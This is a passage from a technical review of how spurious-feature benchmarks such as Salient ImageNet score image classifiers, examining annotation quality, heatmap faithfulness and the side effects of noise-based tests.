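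The five units also overlap. Neuhaus and colleagues took the five training pictures that most activated each unit and counted how often the same picture appeared for two different units of a class. With five units and five pictures per unit, a class can have at most 50 matches. The three worst classes, "badger", "king snake" and "groom", had between 24 and 28. For "badger", three of the units had the same five pictures, so workers who label such a set in effect inspect only two or three features.

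For "groom", four of the units respond to much the same thing, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these votes were 3 to 2 and the other was 4 to 1. Close votes are understandable when a heatmap is ambiguous. For one "Alpine ibex" unit, three workers said the heatmap showed the mountain behind the animal, and two said it showed the animal, one of whom named its leg and head. But the majority vote gives even a doubtful case a firm label, which determines whether the score treats the region as core or spurious. If a unit that responds to a groom's surroundings is labelled core, noise on those surroundings lowers spurious accuracy, and the model appears to rely on the groom.

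Many units serve several classes, which is unavoidable with 2,048 units for 5,000 labelled pairs. Singla and colleagues show a unit for mountains that is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley", "volcano" and a class of mountains. Wang and colleagues count 63.8% of the spurious features as core for some other class. This is not in itself a mistake, because a mountain is part of a volcano but not of a marmot. Neuhaus and colleagues object to a different kind of sharing, in which one unit is labelled for several classes whose images look quite different. Such a unit may respond to more than one pattern, so the tested model could use one of them and not the others.

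### Neural PCA and the missed bird feeder

To get around these limits, Neuhaus and colleagues replaced single units with combinations of units. Let φ(x) be the list of unit activations for a picture x, and w the list of weights that connect the units to the score for a class. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives each unit's contribution to the score:

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x)

The class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Singla and Feizi rank units by their average contribution, which is the unit's entry in the mean of ψ. Neuhaus and colleagues examine how the contributions vary around their mean across images of the class.

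This matters for a cue that appears in only some pictures. Suppose a unit for the beak contributes between 2 and 4 points in every hummingbird picture, with an average of 3. A unit for the feeder contributes 8 points in 15% of the pictures and nothing in the rest, so its average is only 1.2. If five other units have averages above 1.2, the feeder is left off the list. But the feeder unit's variance is 0.15 × 0.85 × 8² = 8.16, and the beak unit's cannot exceed 1, so a ranking by variance ranks the feeder above the beak.

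The method applies principal component analysis to the contributions. It computes their covariance matrix over the training pictures of the class and finds the matrix's eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each eigenvector is a direction along which many units' contributions vary together, and all the directions are at right angles to each other, which makes it harder for two components to repeat the same feature. The amount that component l adds to the class score is

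α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

where ψ̄ is the mean of ψ over the class and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Adding up α_l(x) over all components, plus a constant, gives back the exact class score, so no part of the score is lost.

Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the largest variance. For each, an algorithm made limited changes to a plain grey image to raise α_l as far as possible. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and their heatmaps. They labelled a component spurious if the generated image mainly showed a feeder, the pictures and heatmaps matched it, and a second person agreed. Labelling all thousand classes took about 13 hours.

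For a fair comparison, they also computed the top five components on the same network that Singla and Feizi had annotated. For "hummingbird", the components included the bird feeder, but the five single units did not. The components for "king snake" included hands, and those for "groom" included the bride, ceiling lights and trees. For "English foxhound", two components showed a white fence that no unit showed. The components also repeat themselves, but less than the units do. The worst class, "lumbermill", had 10 matching pictures.

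The annotating network also labels pictures of feeders without birds as hummingbirds, so it had learned the cue. The selection of five units did not reveal this.

The earlier annotations list no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. These include "koala" (the cue is eucalyptus and other plants), "freight car" (graffiti), "indigo bunting" (twigs) and "mountain bike" (forest). Even in the other 54 classes, the two methods may have found different cues.

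The 46% figure is not a general estimate of how many cues single units miss, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from those where their own method had succeeded. They also examined ten components per class rather than five units, on a different robust network. Singla and colleagues found spurious features in 357 classes against 233 for neural PCA, so in at least 124 classes only the single units revealed one. However, Singla and colleagues looked for any spurious feature, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for those that trigger the class alone. Both lists are incomplete, and neural PCA still depends on a robust network, since the generated images would otherwise be meaningless noise.

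### What a missed cue does to a score

A missing annotation can help or hurt a model, depending on the version of the test. Suppose four classifiers for the class "drake" are each right on 95% of clean pictures. Each relies on a single cue, and noise on that cue lowers its accuracy to 55%. The masks cover the water (spurious) and the bird's head (core), but not the reeds or the bird's curled tail.

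| Invented classifier | Core accuracy, 2021 version | Core accuracy, revised | Spurious accuracy, revised | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: uses the water | 55% | 55% | 95% | −0.8 |
| F: uses the reeds | 95% | 55% | 95% | −0.8 |
| G: uses the head | 95% | 95% | 55% | 0.8 |
| H: uses the tail | 95% | 55% | 95% | −0.8 |

Under the 2021 definition, F gets the same core accuracy as G even though it doesn't use the bird, because the noise is added only to the water, which F doesn't use either. A researcher who compared E with F would conclude that F did not rely on spurious cues, when it had learned one that nobody had annotated.

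The revised definition catches F, but H, which recognises drakes by a part of the drake, now gets the same RCS as E and F. The revised test does not require a complete list of spurious features, but its core masks must cover every part of the object that any tested model might use. Spurious cues inside the core mask can still inflate a model's RCS, as may happen for "groom".

### Evidence that standard models use the same cues

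Neuhaus and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' view that most models pick up the same main patterns. To illustrate their cues, they searched OpenImages for pictures that strongly activated a spurious component and that the robust network assigned to the class. From the top 625, they kept pictures without the object that three ordinary networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to the class. This left between 77 pictures for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", or 12% to 29%. They rejected some of the others because the object was in view, so the three networks must have agreed more often than this on pictures without it. Four networks choosing among a thousand labels would almost never agree on an arbitrary wrong one.

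Spurious ImageNet is weaker evidence of transfer because these four networks helped select its images. However, models outside that group also perform poorly on it, including a standard ResNet-101 with a mean AUC of 0.748.

The SpuFix method tests more directly whether another model uses a spurious cue, by changing that model. For each spurious component of the robust network, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction in the other model's features that varied most closely with it across the training pictures of the class. They then removed whatever that direction added to the class score. If the other model did not use the cue, this should not have helped it on pictures of the cue alone. But mean AUC rose, or stayed the same to three decimals, for every model they tested that had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

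The size of the gains is evidence against the claim about degree. SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC in the robust ResNet-50, but only 19% in the ResNet-101, 8% in a ConvNeXt-L and 6% in a ViT-B transformer. Either the robust network's components match only part of what the other models use, or the other models represent the cue along several directions and SpuFix finds only one of them.

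Wang and colleagues offer two correlations as evidence that models rely on the same cues to a similar degree. The average correlation between models' spurious gaps was 0.69. Wang and colleagues also greyed out, blurred or scrambled the region of each of the 5,000 annotated features and recorded how much accuracy a ResNet-50 and a small transformer lost. The two models' losses had a correlation of 0.724.

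A correlation of that size means about half the variation in one model's accuracy losses is associated with variation in the other's. Some of this correlation would arise even if the models relied on different features, because both were tested on the same masked pictures, and hiding a large region lowers almost any model's accuracy more than hiding a small one. A high correlation also doesn't mean the models rely on the features equally. If one model lost three times as much accuracy as the other on every feature, the correlation would be perfect. Most importantly, both calculations cover only cues taken from the robust network. They can show that other models share these cues, but they can't identify cues that other models use and the robust network lacks.

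### Cues that robust training suppresses

There is reason to expect such cues, because adversarial training teaches a network to disregard any pattern that a small change can erase. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that datasets are full of patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people. They call these patterns non-robust features.

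In one experiment, researchers altered each training picture very slightly so that a network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabeled the picture to match. A picture that clearly showed a dog might be labeled a cat. Because the labels were random, they could be predicted only from the slight alterations, not from anything visible in the pictures. A new network trained on this set still did well on unaltered pictures, so whatever it had learned from the alterations must also be present in real photographs.

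A robust network makes little use of patterns too faint to see, and if one of its units did respond to them, the crowd workers would not have known what to call it. Wang and colleagues accept that their method overlooks these patterns, but reply that it arguably should, since they carry no meaning. That is reasonable for listing the recognisable things a model depends on, but less so for comparing how far models depend on anything besides the object, because a pattern too faint to see may still lie in the background and stop predicting the class in photographs from another source.

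How much this damages the masks depends on where the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a mask made from a robust unit for the animal's face would also cover the pattern, even though the robust network ignores that detail. If the patterns are instead dataset artefacts unrelated to anything visible, they could be anywhere in the picture.

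Researchers also disagree about how important non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way that ordinary features are. If they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some changes that fool a network exploit weaknesses specific to its weights and involve no feature of the data. How easily tiny changes fool a standard model is therefore a poor guide to how much of its accuracy comes from cues that the annotating model lacks.

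Wang and colleagues also defend the robust network by noting that adversarially trained models lose more accuracy than expected when spurious cues are scarce, which suggests that they rely on such cues more than other models do. They write that any bias introduced by the choice of network would be towards overlooking core features. Such a bias matters little when ranking pictures by how much of a spurious cue they contain, but it is what penalises classifier H in the revised noise test.

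### How similar robust and standard networks are

Another way to examine the premise is to compare networks' internal features without first deciding what they mean. Researchers usually feed the same photographs to two networks and measure how similarly their features vary. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that this method overstates the similarity. One network might recognise dogs by their fur and another by their ears, but both will respond alike to photographs of dogs because the photographs show both fur and ears.

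To compare two networks, the researchers started with a picture of something other than a dog and adjusted it until the first network's features matched those it had produced for a picture of a dog. If the first network uses only fur, the adjusted picture need not contain ears, and a second network that depends on ears will not respond to it as it would to the dog. Measured this way, similarity between architectures was significantly lower than commonly supposed, though it increased with robustness. In *a better index of similarity*, a summary of the work, Jones adds that making a network more robust makes it more similar to every other architecture, however robust or fragile the other is. This favours annotating a robust network rather than a standard one, but it doesn't show that the similarity is high enough for one network to stand for the rest.

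The same problem affects the correlation of 0.69 between models' spurious gaps, which was measured on unedited photographs. Pictures of otters with a lot of rippling water may also often show wet fur or reeds. If one model relied on the water and another on the reeds, both would do better on such pictures, and their gaps would correlate.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, they confirmed that networks' features become more alike as robustness increases. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, most measures showed a clear increase in similarity for the adjusted images but not for ordinary ones. They compared only networks of equal robustness, so the results concern how well one robust network represents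 other robust networks, whereas most models that researchers score with Salient ImageNet are standard.

Robust networks also agreed with each other less often than standard networks did on the labels of ordinary pictures, despite having more similar features. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer. When they replaced that layer with one trained on the same frozen features, the networks agreed more, even though they became less accurate.

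Singla and Feizi chose units by a ranking that depends on the final layer's weights, which is where these networks differ most. Two networks could therefore have units that detect exactly the same things and still differ in which five rank highest.

### Models trained on other data

If shared cues come from shared data, the premise should be weakest for models trained on something other than ImageNet. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (ICML 2026) supports this by showing that networks become more similar the more their training data or tasks overlap, most clearly for vision models and classifiers. It also shows that image alterations designed to mislead one vision model fool another more easily when the two are similar. This suggests that similar standard models may share fragile cues, which a robust annotating model is least likely to have.

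The main test case is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet ("zero-shot") by choosing the class whose written description best matches the picture. Among the 89 models Wang and colleagues examined, the spurious gaps of zero-shot CLIP models correlated least with those of the other models. These CLIP models also did better on pictures with little of the cue than their accuracy on cue-rich pictures would predict. When researchers kept CLIP's visual features fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet, much of this advantage disappeared. Training on ImageNet's labels seems to have made the final layer use cues that CLIP's features already contained but that its zero-shot answers depended on less.

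The noise test gives a very different result for the same family. Singla and colleagues report an RCS of 0.14 and 0.12 for two zero-shot CLIP transformers, the lowest of all 42 models, and conclude that these are highly susceptible to spurious features. They suggest that the text descriptions may introduce extra weaknesses. Another possibility is that CLIP recognises many objects by parts that the robust ResNet-50's five units never marked, as classifier H does with the tail. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP's convolutional models learned from the same captions but score higher, at 0.28 and 0.22. Hand-drawn masks of the whole object would help separate these possibilities, since they include both the head and the tail, whichever a model uses.

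## Whether heatmaps mark the pixels that matter

The noise test goes wrong if a neural feature's heatmap marks the wrong pixels, even when the feature detects exactly the cue that the tested model uses. Premise 2 rules this out with the assumption that the mask covers the cue and little else.

### From 49 cells to a mask

The masks in Salient ImageNet start out coarse. The ResNet-50 used for annotation halves the width and height of a 224 by 224 pixel image five times, so its last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Each neural feature has one value per cell, and its overall activation is the average of these 49 values. Its neural activation map is the same grid of values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the image.

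One cell is larger than many cues, so a wire ten pixels wide appears in the enlarged map as a soft blob that also covers whatever is beside it. The rescaling also gives the brightest cell the value 1 in every image, even if the feature is barely active there. Singla and Feizi reduce this problem by using a feature's map only on the 65 images of a class that activate it most. When Singla and colleagues later made masks for training models, they used the maps of all of a class's core features on every training image of the class, and they describe the resulting masks as noisier.

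Two other kinds of heatmap are common in this literature. Grad-CAM starts from the same late grid but combines all the features, weighting each by how strongly the class score responds to it. In a ResNet-50, this amounts to multiplying each feature's grid by the weight that connects the feature to the class, adding up the 2,048 results and setting negative values to zero. An input gradient measures how fast the class score would change if a single pixel changed slightly, and is computed for every pixel without using the grid.

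A bright spot on a heatmap invites three different readings:

- The feature is active at that position in the grid.
- The pixels at that position made the feature active.
- The tested model's output depends on those pixels.

A neural activation map shows only where a feature is active in the annotating model. The noise test then measures whether the tested model depends on the pixels in those regions, on the assumption that they show the cue.

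A feature can be active over pixels that did not cause its activity, as with the heatmap that covered both a cougar and the wires the feature responds to. Singla and Feizi gave crowd workers altered images and told them that these could help when a heatmap covered several objects, but the workers seem to have used them little. In explaining their answers, they wrote "highlighted", the study's word for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its word for the altered images, only 29 times. So a misplaced heatmap can produce a wrong label as well as a wrong mask.

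### Masks that miss the object or spill over it

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may cover only part of the feature it is supposed to mark. Core masks can also omit a core feature that is plainly visible, because the dataset masks a feature only in images that rank among the top 65 for it. A photograph might show a drake's head and wings equally clearly but rank among the top 65 only for the head. Its core mask then leaves out the wings, even if workers labelled both features core.

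The size of the dataset suggests that this is common. There are 5,000 class-feature pairs with 65 images each, which makes 325,000 masks for 226,946 images, or about 1.4 per image. At least 57% of the images must have exactly one. A single map may cover all of a small object but will often mark only one part of a large one.

To repair the core masks, Singla and colleagues dilated them. Each round of dilation replaces every pixel of the mask with the largest value in the 5-by-5 window around it, so bright areas grow by two pixels in every direction. They ran 15 rounds, which expanded bright areas by 30 pixels on each side. A bright square 96 pixels (three cells) wide would grow to 156 pixels wide, and its share of the image would rise from 18% to 49%.

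This helps when the missing part of the object is close by. Classifier H, the hypothetical model that recognises drakes by their tails, no longer appears to rely on the background if the tail is within 30 pixels of the marked head. In a close-up, where the bird fills the frame, the tail is too far from the head for this to help.

The added margin also includes some background. Suppose a classifier recognises drakes by the ripples next to the bird. It is correct on 95% of clean images and on 55% when there is noise on the ripples. With the original mask, the ripples count as non-core and the classifier gets an RCS of −0.8. With the dilated mask, they count as core and the RCS becomes 0.8, the same as for a classifier that uses the bird's head. A third classifier, which uses the far shore of the lake, still gets −0.8, although it relies on the background no more than the ripple classifier does.

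Many spurious cues touch the object, such as the fingers under a Band Aid or the flame on a match, and a 30-pixel margin is most likely to hide these cues. In discussing training, Singla and colleagues write that dilation creates a bias in favour of spurious features near the core ones, and they trained their own models on undilated masks. But their RCS scores for all 42 models use the dilated masks.

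Defining the non-core region as everything outside the core mask removed much of the overlap between core and spurious masks. Some overlap remains because the masks are soft. Where the dilated mask is 0.5, the core-noise and non-core-noise images both get noise with a standard deviation of 0.125.

Moayeri and colleagues checked this more directly using RIVAL10's hand-drawn masks for attributes such as floppy ears. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IOU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For each attribute, they searched a robust ResNet-50 for the feature whose Grad-CAM maps best matched the drawn masks, comparing them on the ten training images of a class that activated the feature most. On new images, this feature's IOU averaged above 0.5 in the cases they considered. A feature's activation is the average of its own grid, so Grad-CAM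 for a single feature gives practically the same picture as a neural activation map.

An IOU of 0.5 is respectable for a map made from 49 cells, but if the map and the attribute are equally large, a third of each lies outside the other. The people who drew masks for RIVAL10 averaged 0.745 against reference masks on check images. The 0.5 is also close to a best case, since the researchers used drawn masks to pick the best of the network's features for each attribute. Salient ImageNet had no drawn masks to use for this selection.

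### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Some researchers use heatmaps of the tested model to see what it relies on. This works only if the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model's output depended on. An unfaithful map can still look convincing, because people expect a bird classifier to depend on the bird and accept a map that highlights it.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the heatmaps after each step. This destroys what the network learned, so a method's maps should change a great deal if it explains the network's behaviour. Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation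 is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also stayed almost the same.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Its Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten digit still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a model.

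Grad-CAM's pass on the randomisation test is not clear-cut. On one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for an ImageNet classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the test a bare minimum requirement. A map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong pixels.

Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the results. In pictures with one main object, any reasonable map highlights that object. The researchers therefore used pictures with several objects and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted whichever object determined the label and passed the test.

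Randomising the tested model would leave the masks in Salient ImageNet unchanged, because they come from another network. Hand-drawn masks don't depend on the tested model either, and this does no harm as long as the mask only marks where the cue is. But it means that a bright region in a neural activation map is not evidence that the tested model uses that region. That evidence has to come from the drop in accuracy.

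### Heatmaps of models with planted cues

A stricter test needs models whose reliance on spurious cues is already known. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by adding artificial cues to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and dog photographs, and the cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

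To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They used a model as an example of reliance if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as a normal model if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then used SSIM again to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the cue. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high similarity, while random images score close to 0. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag.

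| Images | Heatmap method | Similarity to the ideal map, model that relies on the tag | Same, model that does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

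The heatmaps mark the tag when the model relies on it, but they also seem to mark it when the model does not. For dogs, the input gradients of the normal model resembled the ideal map at least as closely as those of the model that used the tag. Part of the similarity may come from large areas where both maps are nearly blank, which would raise all the values but would not explain why the two models' values are so close. Someone who saw only the heatmap of a normal model could easily conclude that it relied on the tag.

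The blurred background was harder still, and no method marked it reliably. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues did not clearly reject the models that relied on them, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method that tests for a concept named in advance clearly rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It compares explanations in a different way and argues that some may reveal cues nobody has named beforehand.

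These experiments did not include Grad-CAM or neural activation maps, so their error rates don't apply directly to Salient ImageNet. Salient ImageNet's crowd workers also had an advantage over the participants who had no warning, because they were told to decide whether each highlighted thing belonged to the object. Still, the false alarms are a reason not to substitute a heatmap for the noise test.

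### What the theorems rule out

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is complete if the importance values it gives to the parts of an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a neutral baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models equal the sum of its values for each. The widely used methods Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

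A model with a single input shows how completeness can mislead. Suppose the input is the amount of water, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph, and the model's output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 for the photograph. Any complete method must give water an importance of 1, however the output changes between those two points. If the output reaches 1 at half the amount of water and stays there, removing a little water from the photograph changes nothing. If the output rises to 1.5 and then falls back to 1, removing a little water raises it.

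The theorem does not show that these methods fail on every model, only that they can. It also does not cover plain input gradients, which are not complete, or neural activation maps, which do not divide up the output of the tested model. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model many times on altered inputs can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. This finding favours the noise test, which alters inputs by adding noise to a region and counts the resulting errors, although a faulty mask still sends the noise to the wrong place.

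*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about features that occur together, as objects and spurious cues do. When features are collinear, meaning that one largely predicts the other, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally accurate models can rely on such features to different degrees, so a ranking that is right for one model is wrong for another. The paper's examples are models such as boosted trees and random forests, not image heatmaps, but its reasoning gives some support to testing each classifier separately instead of assuming that one ranking of cues holds for all.

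### When a cue's effect leaves its original place

Enlarging a 7-by-7 grid into a mask assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it, but the network's design does not guarantee this. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring cells, so the area that can influence a cell grows with depth. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, a cell over the duck can draw on pixels from almost anywhere in the image, though nearby pixels usually count for more. Transformers mix information even more freely because their attention layers let every patch take in information from every other patch, so a patch of sky can carry information about the duck.

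Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far a cue's effect moves. They ran a classifier on an image and on a matching image without the cue, for instance a waterbird on water and the same bird without the water. Then they went through the network layer by layer. At each layer, they took the run on the original image, replaced the values at the cue's position with those from the run without the cue, and let the network finish. They computed

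withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

where each score is for the class that the model assigned to the original image. Suppose the score is 6 with water and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, the withdrawability is 0.9, and nearly all of the water's effect still passes through the place where the water was. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, the withdrawability is 0.1.

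They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's position. They call it lock-in when withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. The experiments used Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars, which combines types of car with both a background and a second object.

| Dataset | Model | Locality falls before withdrawability (% of cases) | Lock-in occurs (% of cases) | Median depth of lock-in (0 = input, 1 = output) |
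|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7 | 90.8 | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 88.5 | 93.1 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 82.9 | 89.4 | 0.62 |

In a typical case, the cue's position stops controlling its effect about three-fifths of the way through the network. This lock-in point depends on a chosen threshold, but it also predicted how well corrections would work, which was not part of its definition. When Wang and Lu tried to correct the models' predictions by resetting the values at the cue's position, the best correction before lock-in gave 6.1 to 8.6 points more accuracy on the hardest group of images than the best correction after it.

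Neural activation maps come from the end of the convolutional layers, well past this point. A feature that responds to water could be active in cells over the bird, and the mask would then put noise on the bird. We don't know how often this happens in Salient ImageNet, because Wang and Lu did not test activation maps or robust networks, and their models learned from datasets with unusually strong spurious cues. Crowd workers confirmed that most maps highlight a consistent attribute, so it is unlikely that the maps are usually misplaced. However, a map can consistently highlight the bird while the feature responds to the water around it.

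Adding noise to the image itself avoids this difficulty because the cue has not yet spread at the input. Replacing the cue's pixels with those of the matching image removes its whole effect by definition. Wang and Lu's result therefore counts against making masks from late layers, not against testing a model by editing pixels. With a hand-drawn mask, the edit is in the right place however far the information spreads afterwards.

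### Do robust models give better maps?

Defenders of Salient ImageNet can reply that the annotating model is adversarially robust, and that heatmaps from robust models are more trustworthy. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) gives good evidence for this in a simple setting. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset has one block with a handwritten digit and another with a meaningless square patch, and only the digit determines the label. The input gradients of standard networks consistently highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

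The standard networks' error seems to depend on the layout varying from image to image. When the digit was always in the top block, their gradients highlighted the right block. Photographs are more like the version with a varying layout, since a duck and the water around it can be anywhere in the frame, which favours using a robust annotating model. But BlockMNIST has just two unconnected blocks, and the experiment examined gradients at the pixels, so it does not show that a robust network's late grid separates a duck from the water it sits in.

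Moayeri and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with drawn object masks for the standard and robust models they had tested with noise. They counted pixels above half the map's maximum brightness as marked, then computed the intersection over union (IOU) of the marked pixels and the object. Average overlap was similar across models, even though their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) under noise differed widely. Four other measures of agreement between maps and objects did not consistently separate the models either. Robust ResNets showed high agreement but had the lowest RFS of any group.

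If a high overlap meant that a model relied on the object, robust ResNets should have had a high RFS. One of the two measures might be wrong. Grad-CAM might place a robust network's evidence on the object when part of it came from the background, which is possible because information spreads through the layers. Or noise in the background might disrupt robust networks for reasons unrelated to any cue there, which would lower their RFS.

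Both could also be right. Grad-CAM shows where the evidence for a class lies in an unedited image, while RFS measures how accuracy responds to noise. A model could draw most of its evidence from the object but still need a little from the background to classify correctly, so noise there would make it mislabel many images. Overlap may also fail to distinguish models, since a coarse map centred on the object has about the same IOU whether the background contributes a little or a lot.

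RFS uses drawn masks instead of activation maps, so misplaced heatmaps cannot explain why it differs between models. Researchers could find out which measure tracks reliance by applying both to models with planted cues, where they know in advance which models use the background.

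## What noise changes besides the cue

A hand-drawn mask can keep noise on the water and off the duck, but it can't control what the noise does to the water. Singla and colleagues argue that noise in a region should have no effect on a model that doesn't use what the region shows, so a loss of accuracy proves that the model uses it. This reasoning requires the noise to weaken the cue and do nothing else (premise 3).

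### Grain and water

A very simple classifier shows how the argument can fail. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "duck" if the total passes a threshold. Let x be the background pixels and w their weights, so that the background contributes w · x to the total. Noise of strength σ on the background shifts the total by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation

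σ · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. The typical shift is the same whatever the background shows, so it can't measure what the background contributes.

Suppose two hypothetical classifiers, J and K, score a picture with 40,000 background pixels. J's background weights alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 in a chessboard pattern. These weights cancel out on smooth water, so the water adds nothing to the score, but noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.01 × √40,000 = 0.5 points. K gives every background pixel the same weight, 0.00025. Water with a brightness of 0.4 adds 4 points to K's score, while the same noise shifts it by only about 0.01 because the random changes average out over so many pixels.

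If J gets many pictures right by less than half a point, it will lose accuracy under noise, and the test would wrongly indicate that J uses the water. K could depend entirely on the water and lose almost no accuracy.

Real networks are more complex, but they contain detectors of both kinds. Many units in their early layers respond to edges and fine alternating patterns, and noise is full of these. Most networks also discard negative responses, so noise raises the average activity of these units instead of cancelling out. Cues like the blue of the sea or the brightness of the sky are closer to what K uses.

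A person can still see the water under noise at σ = 0.25, so if a model loses accuracy, either the noise kept it from detecting the water or the noise itself changed its predictions.

Noise can also change average brightness. Moayeri and colleagues clip noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1, so noise can darken a white pixel but not brighten it, and a bright sky turns greyer. A white pixel averages about 0.95 at their weakest noise strength and 0.72 at their strongest.

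### How noise reaches the untouched object

Even if the mask is perfect, noise on the background can change how a network processes the duck, because the network's layers mix information from different parts of the picture.

Noise in the background can change a model's prediction even when the features over the object stay the same, because the model averages features across the whole image. Suppose a duck covers 10 of the 49 cells that a ResNet-50 averages, and a feature for its bill has the value 5 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 1.02. If noise over the water raises a feature for woven mesh from 0 to 1.5 in the other 39 cells, that feature averages 1.19. If the two classes weight their features equally, the model now predicts "window screen" instead of "drake", even though it never used the water to recognize the duck.

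Noise may also affect the result through normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. Some kinds, such as group normalisation, compute the scale from the picture itself. Suppose the values have a variance of 1 everywhere and noise raises it to 4 over four-fifths of the picture. The overall variance becomes 3.4, and dividing by its square root shrinks the values over the untouched duck to 54% of what they were. Batch normalisation, which standard ResNets use, applies a fixed scale at test time, so noise in one place can't change the scale elsewhere. However, the noisy values may fall outside the range seen in training, when the scale was set.

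Singla and colleagues report results for one such pair of networks, VGG19, an older convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation. Noise outside the core region lowered accuracy by 11.4 points without batch normalisation and by 7.9 points with it. This gives no sign that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable to background noise, though the two networks also have different weights.

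Moayeri and colleagues suspect that disturbances spread further in ResNets than in transformers. When they greyed out the backgrounds of images, a retrained final layer could still classify the objects accurately from transformers' features, but not from ResNets'. If noise spreads in the same way, background noise disrupts a ResNet's processing of the object more than a transformer's, and this adds more to the ResNet's loss of accuracy.

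As a control, testers could add the same noise around objects photographed against plain backdrops unrelated to the class. A similar fall in accuracy on these images would suggest that the noise itself, rather than the loss of the water, explains much of the original drop.

### Equal noise on unequal areas

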